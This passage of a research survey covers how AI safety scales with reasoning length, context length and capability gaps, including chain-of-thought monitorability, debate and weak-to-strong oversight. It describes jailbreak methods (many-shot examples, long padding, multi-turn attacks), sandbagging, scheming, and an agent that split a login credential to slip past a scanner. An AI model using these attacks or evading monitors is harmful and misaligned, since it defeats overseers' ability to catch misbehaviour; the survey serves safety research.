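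A commenter added that the main finding may be trivial. If harder tasks cause more random mistakes but don't make a model pursue the wrong goal more often, the share of error due to variance will rise automatically.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison of longer and shorter answers to the same question. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the options than a short one can, so longer answers would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering them. This objection does not dispute the correlation between answer length and variation, but it weakens the inference from that correlation to a conclusion about the models.

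In a reply, Sohl-Dickstein argued that the measure concerns what failures look like, not how many there are. A model that pursued a different wrong goal each time would be less dangerous than one that always pursued the same one. A secretly scheming model would consistently bring about the wrong outcome, which would appear as bias. Sohl-Dickstein also expects measured trends to predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Such trends have often held from small systems to much larger ones.

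One author conceded part of the criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name for something closer to the consistency of errors across samples, and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. The team then revised its blog post.

Sohl-Dickstein's argument about scheming works only if the tests include situations where a schemer would act on its goal. Most of the tasks were exams and software repairs, where a model with a hidden goal would have little reason to give wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues also believed that the training goals for these tasks had no significant flaws. The experiments are therefore useful evidence of how models make mistakes on difficult work, but they provide very little evidence about whether a capable model would consistently pursue a wrong goal.

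### Resistance to attack

Longer reasoning can also make models harder to manipulate. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against many kinds of attack in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). On tasks with clear rules, asking for more reasoning usually lowered the attacks' success rate, often almost to zero. Human attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning setting as at the lowest, although the number was about the same across the three settings in between.

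Longer reasoning helped less, or not at all, when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could then rephrase a request until it no longer clearly broke a rule, and more reasoning did not help the model refuse. In some experiments, attacks first became more successful as reasoning increased, because a model with very little reasoning could not follow the attacker's instructions. Success fell only as reasoning increased further.

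Zaremba and colleagues found that asking models to reason longer made them more resistant to attacks on average. But at all except the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of responses than in those of median length, and these long responses often seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. Work on accuracy and consistency found the same difference between requested length and the length a response happens to reach. An operator could therefore raise the reasoning setting for protection and still treat an unusually long response as a warning sign.

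Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with reasoning lengths of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They enforced the length more strictly, by cutting off the reasoning at the limit or adding the word "Wait" if the model finished early. With more reasoning, the models got better at ignoring instructions planted in a document and at keeping secrets in their prompts, but their refusal of plainly harmful requests barely changed.

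These results counted only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning, they found that all three kinds of failure became more common as it got longer. Each additional token is another chance to write something harmful or reveal a secret, so the risk accumulates as it does over repeated attempts. How much these failures matter depends on the attack. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it.

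A model that can use outside tools while it reasons may take a harmful action before it reaches its answer, so hiding its reasoning does not remove the problem. In simulated tool use, longer reasoning led to more unsafe actions. The models tested had no built-in ability to use tools, so this is only preliminary evidence about models that have it.

The benefit also depends on the model's earlier training and the strength of the attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models that process both images and text on images altered to mislead them. Extra computation mainly helped models that already had some resistance from training. It did little for the others under strong attacks, but began to help them when the attacks were weaker.

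## Whether written reasoning stays informative as models grow

Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to learn why it acted as it did and to catch misbehavior. This helps only if the reasoning contains the relevant information. Early experiments suggested that reasoning becomes less informative as models grow, while later ones found the opposite on some tasks. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have used "faithfulness" to mean several different properties.

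### Dependence, disclosure and monitorability

An answer depends on the written steps if changing the steps would change the answer. The steps disclose an influence on the answer if they mention it. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can use what a model writes or does to predict a stated property of that model's behavior.

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out what influenced it. Suppose a patient mentions a hunch that the answer to a medical question is B. The model writes an argument for B that never mentions the hunch, then answers B because of that argument. A different argument would have led to a different answer, but a reader can't tell that the patient's opinion shaped the argument.

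Written steps can also show what influenced an answer without affecting the answer themselves. For example, a model might write that a note in the file gives the result as 12 and that it will use that number. If it would have copied the number without writing anything, the answer does not depend on the steps.

Written reasoning can be monitorable even when it is incomplete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 while doing long multiplication. A monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the reasoning. But even complete reasoning doesn't help a monitor that can't understand it.

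### How the conclusion about size changed

The first evidence on model size was about whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had Anthropic models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning. They counted how often the answer stayed the same, which would suggest that the model did not need the reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, the 175B model changed its answer less often than the 13B model.

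Larger models may depend less on their written reasoning because they can often predict the answer before writing anything. On one set of grade-school science questions, a 175B-parameter model scored 96% both with and without reasoning. Results on addition problems were consistent with this explanation, since larger models depended less on their reasoning, and models of any given size depended on it less for easier sums.

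Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, showed that this measure is also affected by a preference for particular answer letters, which weak models often have. A model that always chooses A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it scores as if it ignored its reasoning, even though it would choose A whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, measured how often the model still chose the same letter, and divided the original score by that rate. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary models answering questions with four options.

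| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always correct | 100% | 25% | 4 |

A higher score is supposed to mean less dependence on the reasoning. In tests on three open model families, the correction removed most of the apparent difference between very small models and slightly larger ones. But the corrected score rose with accuracy, which explained 74% of its variation. The last row of the table shows one reason. A model that is always correct must give the same answer twice, and when the options are shuffled, the letter it chooses changes with the position of the correct option. A high score may therefore show only that a model is good at the task.

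Among Llama 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, the larger ones still appeared to depend less on their written reasoning under both versions of the measure. They were also more accurate, so the result can't separate lower dependence from greater ability.

### A task that requires the written steps

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoided some of these problems with a task whose every intermediate step has one correct value. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue from there. In this short example, the edit comes after the first swap:

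| Step | Correct arrangement | Arrangement after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | C A B D (inserted) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B A D C | C A D B |

A model that answers C A D B has followed the edit, while one that answers B A D C has ignored the written arrangement and worked out the correct one from the original problem.

Xin tested 25 open-weight models and training checkpoints. Larger models followed the edit more often in all three families that offered a range of sizes:

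| Family (post-trained models) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 18% at 0.6B | 91% at 4B | 99.6% at 14B |
| Gemma 3 | 27% at 1B | 85% at 4B | 98% at 12B |
| Llama 3 | 7% at 1B | 29% at 3B | 73% at 8B |

Qwen3 models without post-training showed a similar rise, from 16% to 97%.

The direction differs from the 2023 result because these models could not do the task without the written steps. When they had to answer immediately, the more capable models were right 4.1% of the time on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. The written arrangement was the only usable record of where the letters were, and larger models were better at continuing from it. By contrast, a large model may be able to answer a grade-school science question without written steps, so the steps make little difference.

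Greater size therefore helps a model use its written steps, but it also increases the number of problems the model can solve without them. Xin's results showed both effects. On problems with only two swaps, post-trained Qwen3 models solved 9% without writing anything at 0.6B and 58% at 14B. Xin expects models to eventually depend less on such short chains of reasoning as they improve.

The evidence that small models depend less on their steps is weaker than the table suggests. To count as following an edit, a model also has to carry out the remaining swaps correctly, and small models often made mistakes. Returning to the correct arrangement would have shown that a model was ignoring the text, but no model did so in more than 6% of cases. When Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit, the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model's rate of following edits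 rose from 18% to 44%, still far below the largest model's. Ability may explain some of the remaining gap too, because a model that gets the earlier swaps right can still get later ones wrong.

It is much clearer that the largest models' answers depended almost entirely on what they had written. That finding comes from one artificial task and models of up to 14B parameters, with Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode turned off. It may not apply to other kinds of reasoning. Xin cites a study in which larger models recovered better from errors planted in mathematical reasoning. A maths question usually contains what a model needs to redo a faulty calculation, so a capable model can depend less on any single step.

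### Measuring monitorability

A safety team usually wants to know whether a monitor would notice a particular behavior. Testing whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or whether the model discloses what influenced it, doesn't settle this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations that test it more directly, covering 24 test environments. Some add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and ask the monitor whether it changed the answer. Others ask the monitor which method the model used to solve a problem, or whether the model's output has a certain property, such as exploiting a loophole in a coding test.

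The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. If a monitor flags 80% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer and clears 90% of the others, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. One that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25, so a score of 0.25 is not evidence that a monitor is useful.

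In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors also generally scored higher when models reasoned for longer. Asking the model a follow-up question after it answered, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of that benefit came from the new reasoning the question prompted rather than from the model's direct reply.

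OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early and then changed little. An apparent late drop on one test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) was noise. Guan and colleagues explain that the model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, so many of the cases counted as misses by the monitor were ordinary wrong answers. The team now uses some samples to check that the model's behavior changed and separate samples to score the monitor. With this method, too few valid cases remain after about step 600 to score the monitor reliably.

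Two training runs from one company are a narrow basis for a general claim, and in smaller experiments monitorability depended on the training data. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two open models, with 1.5B and 4B parameters, on different kinds of problems. In the first 300 steps, monitorability rose by up to 0.15 with a broad mixture of data but by only 0.06 with science problems alone. Over the next 500 steps, it rose further with the broad mixture but did not return to its earlier peak with mathematics alone. Monitorability did not reliably improve with task performance.

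Xiong and colleagues also found lower monitorability on harder problems, but most of their tests supplied a hint. A model that can't solve a hard problem can take the hint without writing out any steps. A hard task makes written steps necessary only if the model has no such shortcut, so this finding need not conflict with Xin's.

Longer reasoning in a finished model raised monitorability, but allowing longer answers during training lowered it. When Xiong and colleagues raised the 1.5B model's training limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Anyone claiming that longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor therefore has to specify whether the extra length comes during training or use.

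### A large model reasoning briefly or a small one reasoning longer

A larger model performs more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test whether this reduces monitorability, OpenAI pre-trained a series of models with compute that differed by a factor of up to about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several reasoning settings and compared monitorability between models that performed equally well.

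In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer running a large model at a low reasoning setting could therefore use extra computation in either of two ways. Raising the setting would improve the large model's performance. Switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer, with the same amount of computation, would result in slightly lower performance than that but much better monitoring. OpenAI calls this loss of performance a "monitorability tax".

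A smaller model that reasons for longer can replace a larger one only on tasks the smaller model can do at all, and it may fail on those that most need a large model. It may also take longer to finish, which OpenAI did not measure, and longer reasoning can introduce errors. OpenAI trained each model in the experiment only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. OpenAI measured capability only on subjects close to the training tasks, so the trade-off could be different on other subjects.

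### What later models show

OpenAI has since run these evaluations on newer models and published the results in system cards, the safety reports it issues with its models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely released model, reported that monitorability had fallen relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 evaluations had found little sign of decline.

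OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, even when nobody had asked Astra to evade monitoring. Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Comparing the models at the medium reasoning setting made the gap look especially large, because Astra wrote much less than Sol there and more often wrote almost nothing. The gap largely closed in three test environments when the comparison used longer reasoning of equal length.

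It remained in two others, one of which tests whether a patient's stated opinion affects answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. Across the evaluations, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

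The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison does not show that size caused the decline. The decline is consistent with results from MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark. According to Xin, MonitorBench found that more capable models were generally harder to monitor. It also found that monitoring was easier when the factors that decided the outcome shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer.

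The range of tasks for which models need written reasoning also appears to be shrinking. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, the model could do many more tasks than earlier models could, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks models can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a setting without reasoning, but it warns that if the need for written reasoning declines similarly in future models, its current monitoring would soon become much less reliable for many kinds of misbehavior.

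## Context length: safety behavior in long inputs and long conversations

A model's context window can hold instructions, documents, earlier messages and tool output as well as written reasoning, and together these can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Most safety tests have used short prompts, so they cover only the low end of this range.

### Tokens, turns and content

As a conversation gets longer, it usually accumulates more tokens, more turns (a turn is a user message and the model's reply), and more harmful or misleading material in the context. These can also grow separately. Pasting a novel into one message adds over 100,000 tokens in a single turn, while fifty one-line exchanges add only a few thousand.

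A model might refuse a dangerous request at the start of a conversation but comply after 60 messages, some of them harmful. The cause could be the distance from the developer's instructions, the back-and-forth, or the harmful content, and each would need a different remedy. A tester can separate these causes by changing one at a time. Replacing the harmful messages with harmless ones of the same length shows whether the harmful content matters. Putting the same text into a single message shows whether the back-and-forth matters.

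A long conversation also gives a model more chances to fail, as repeated attempts do, so it is more likely to include a harmful reply even if the model is as safe at the end as at the start. To show that safety declines during a conversation, testers have to compare the failure rate of late replies with that of early ones.

### Harmless padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, varied the length of the context while keeping the request the same. They gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required simulated tools, such as a search engine, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, or 800,000 for one model. They used the easiest version of each task, which the models could do without padding, so that failures would point to the padding and not to a lack of skill. These are the results when the padding was random tokens placed after the task:

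| Model and context window | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
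| GPT-5, 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 |

It is unclear how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell with 200,000 tokens of padding. The rate is given as about 10% in the paper's summary, but as half the original rate, which would be about 40%, in the results section.

A lower refusal rate is dangerous only if the model can still do what it no longer refuses. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could not complete even the harmless tasks. Shorter inputs are probably more worrying, because its refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens but its ability collapsed only between 50,000 and 100,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same problem on a smaller scale. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its refusals dipped and it completed more of the harmful tasks.

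A higher refusal rate can mislead too. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as it got worse at everything, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of these refusals. They also found a few cases in which a model refused only after starting the task, when it may already have taken a harmful step.

The effect of length also depends on the type and position of the padding. GPT-4.1-nano scored higher on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction than when it was random tokens. It scored lowest when the padding was other task descriptions, which add confusing content as well as length. Padding before the task reduced performance less than padding after it. The study covers at most 44 tasks, and the hosting companies may have added their own safety filters, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that models changed in opposite directions.

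Longer inputs can also make the same model either more or less safe. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put text from a 1908 book about horses before a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and tested them on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model with no added protection.

| Tokens of padding | Attacks the model resisted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% |
| 8,192 | 52.5% |
| 16,384 | 50.6% |
| 32,768 | 45.9% |
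| 65,536 | 35.9% |

A tester who stopped at 32,768 tokens would have concluded that padding did no harm. The pattern may not apply to other attacks, because Lowet and Kurzeja used only this family of jailbreaks. They excluded the others because padding had large effects on them even without a defense, which would have made the defenses hard to compare.

### Harmful examples

The content of a long context can weaken refusals much more directly. In 2024, Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker gives the model many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before making one. The attack's success rises smoothly with the number of examples. Long context windows made the attack practical because they have room for more examples.

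Models learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this learning affects the way two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, process a harmful request. They measured the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and mapped where harmful and harmless prompts normally fall. With one harmful example before it, the request fell among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily toward the harmless prompts with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and fell among them with 16.

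Chen and colleagues explain this drift by treating the examples as a brief round of training. If dᵢ is the shift in activations that a training step of size 1 on example i would cause, then N examples shift the request by approximately

shift ≈ (η/N)(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)

where η is the size of the imagined training step. The derivation is weaker than the paper suggests. It assumes from the start that reading the examples has the same effect as training on them, an idea taken from earlier theory. The formula also averages over the examples. If they all push in the same direction with the same force, 16 of them cause no larger shift than one, unless η grows with N. The formula therefore doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger. The measured drift is better evidence that the effect builds up gradually, though only in two small models and with at most 16 examples.

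The training analogy led Chen and colleagues to a simple defense that adds one fixed example of a refused request after the user's request. They report that this substantially reduced the success of several context-based attacks on the two small models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute this to the refusal pulling the request's activations back toward the harmful region. That can't be literally true in models like Llama, where each token is affected only by the tokens before it, so the added example can change only what comes after it, including the answer.

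### Protections that fade and protections that hold

Developers often put safety rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the context. Lowet and Kurzeja compared such instructions with changes to the model's internal computation. They tested a short safety instruction and a long summary of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.

One of the internal methods, refusal steering, finds the average difference between a model's activations on harmful requests that it refuses and on harmless ones that it answers. It then adds a multiple of that difference, v, to the activations h at every token:

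h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. The other method, a constitutional adapter, is a small set of trained changes. The researchers trained one set on stories and advice that illustrate the constitution and another on similar documents without its values, then subtracted the second from the first. The adapter in the table changes the model's weights, and so its activations at every token.

| Protection | Average gain against four single-prompt jailbreaks, no padding | Effect of padding | Average gain against two attacks spread over a conversation |
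|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction | 22 points | Fades | 4 points |
| Constitution summary as an instruction | 23 points | Fades | 2 points |
| Refusal steering | 24 points | Holds | 8 points |
| Constitutional adapter | 31 points | Holds | 30 points |

Gains are measured as increases in the share of attacks that Qwen3.5-4B resisted. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs. The researchers tested the effect of padding on only one of the four single-prompt jailbreaks, the family they had used to test the unprotected model. With enough padding between the instructions and the attack, the model did worse with the instructions than without them. The internal methods remained effective at lengths of up to 65,536 tokens, although the adapters were trained on documents of at most 8,192 tokens.

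Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that instructions lose influence as the context grows because they work through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention divides a fixed total weight among those tokens. If an instruction has 100 tokens, each with 50 times the weight of a padding token, it gets half of the total weight when there are 5,000 tokens of padding and 7% when there are 65,000. A change applied at every token does not depend on a share of this weight, and it acts on the answer directly, however long the context is.

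Dilution is a plausible but incomplete explanation. It would shrink an instruction's benefit toward zero, but it wouldn't make the instruction harmful. Dilution does fit the success of Chen and colleagues' defense, which is also text in the context but is placed right next to the answer.

A defense that holds up when a prompt is padded can still fail in a long conversation. Refusal steering, which acts at every token, held up under padding but did little against attacks that developed over several turns. The adapter helped much more against those attacks. The attackers also adjusted their messages to the model's replies, so the difference between the padding and multi-turn results is not due to the number of turns alone. The adapter also made the model refuse more harmless requests and made it worse at coding and using tools.

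Safety instructions can still help larger models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in the system prompt, in single-turn and multi-turn tests. This need not conflict with the padding result, because a conversation can have many turns and still be much shorter than 65,000 tokens.

Developers can also train a model to keep following instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that works on its own for hours or days. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer, though it gives no figures. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. In one case, the model had split a login credential into pieces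 to get past a scanner, so checking each action separately was not enough.

### Long conversations with chatbots

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement is first-hand evidence that the problem occurred in use, but OpenAI did not say how often it occurred or how long the conversations were.

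A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it had found to apply safety rules more consistently. It updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports gains by topic, such as a rise in safe responses from 80.5% to 89.0% on a test about self-harm instructions, but not by conversation length.

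A model may also need the earlier parts of a long conversation to recognize a risk, because a request can look harmless until it is connected with something the user wrote much earlier. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) introduced short notes that record serious warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones. It also reported that OpenAI's updates had improved safe responses within long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

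Anthropic's results show how much a single-message test can miss. In December 2025, Anthropic reported how often its models responded appropriately to users in conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Single message, clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
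| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The single-message scores differ by at most 1.5 points, while the scores in the last column differ by up to 55 points. The three tests used different scenarios and standards, so the lower scores in conversations don't measure the effect of length. In the last test, the model continued real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, and it read their replies as its own, so the test added misleading material as well as more turns.

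The same method gave a much worse result for sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.5 did very well when a simulated user talked with it from the start, but it corrected course in only 10% of the conversations it took over from older models. Anthropic attributes this partly to having reduced the model's tendency to push back, which users could find excessive.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card from November 2025 describes tests that use very long conversations seeded with bad replies from past models. By the time of its GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, OpenAI had added simulated users who respond to what the model writes. The GPT-6 Astra system card from September 2026 also includes tests with conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent.

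Fixed conversations make comparisons fair because every model gets the same history, but the model being tested might never have written the replies in it. Simulated users produce more realistic conversations, but a safer model's better early replies may give it a history with less harmful content in it. The model could then behave more safely late in the conversation because of that history rather than because length affects it less.

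## Capability gap: how far a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. As the capability gap grows, the supervisor has a harder time recognizing the system's mistakes. Researchers usually study scalable oversight by having a small model supervise a larger one on questions with known answers, so they can measure how often the supervision fails.

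### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak model's faulty answers. They trained a small supervisor on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a large student on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the highest score it could reach. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the supervisor and this ceiling that the student covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

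PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. The PGR is 0% if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it reaches the ceiling despite the faulty labels.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already knows a lot about a task from pre-training, so the weak labels only have to indicate what people want from it. How much of the gap the students recovered depended on the task:

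| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Trend for larger students with the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Fell |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly level |

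Performance gap recovered (PGR) can fall even when the student improves. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, a student that reaches 65% against a ceiling of 70% has a PGR of 50%, while a larger student that reaches 70% against a ceiling of 90% has a PGR of 33%. In chess, however, the students' accuracy leveled off and may have declined at the largest sizes. Results were weakest on the preference task, which is the most relevant to alignment because developers use it to train reward models.

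Students with much weaker supervisors could also train for too long. On the preference task, they improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data because they started learning their supervisors' mistakes. Students with only slightly weaker supervisors usually kept improving. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct answers, which people overseeing a superhuman system might not have.

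Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student. It slightly reduced performance for smaller students, so the method went from harmful to helpful as the gap grew.

These results may be too favorable. The models' pre-training data contained plenty of human-level work on these tasks but may contain few examples of superhuman work. The students were also surprisingly bad at copying their supervisors' errors, and larger students copied fewer of them. Human errors could be much easier for a future model to imitate, because it will have been trained on so much human writing.

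*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to follow instructions using a weaker model's answers gave larger gains when the gap between the two was smaller. Its method favors words that preference training made more likely in the weak model. Students with 7B parameters gained more from 7B teachers than from 1.5B ones, but a 7B teacher is also a better teacher, so this comparison does not show that the gap itself matters. A 7B student gained more from a 3B teacher than a 3B student did from a 1.5B teacher, although the size ratio was slightly larger in the first pair.

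Weak supervision can also harm the stronger model. Training Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary answers from a 3B model, without the preference training, lowered its average score from 35.2 to 23.4. The new method raised it to 52.7. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the main limits on what a student can learn are the weak model's quality and the training objective. It also warns against training for too long on weak labels.

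### Debate with a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help a weak judge. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks a winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it.

In studies from 2024, the benefit of debate depended on whether the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the passage that a question was about (recounted in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, so part of the benefit came from the debaters finding evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested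 weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found that debate helped little or not at all.

Some of these experiments also made the consultant defend an answer it would not have chosen, which makes consultancy look worse as a baseline. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting one model propose and defend its own answer, while a critic could agree or disagree. The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer. They scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

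| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Difference | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% and 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% and 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% and 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% and 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
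| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% and 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The difference in problem-solving ability does not predict well how much debate helps. The first two pairings have almost the same difference but very different results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

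When debate helped, it was mainly because the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

A weak judge can also do no better after a debate than by choosing at random between the debaters' answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult exam questions on which two expert models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The two weak judges answered 19.6% correctly without help and 49.2% after a debate. Random choice between the experts' answers would have scored 50%, so the debate seems to have helped mostly by narrowing the options to two.

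In Jiang and colleagues' cooperative alternative to debate, the experts looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their answers. Judges then reached 62.1% accuracy. The experts nearly always came to agree, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method therefore improves accuracy mostly by letting the experts decide, which offers little protection if they are dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume the experts are honest. The method's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With one pair of experts, it was 6.3 points better for the weakest judges but about 3 to 4 points worse for stronger ones.

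### Training with debate

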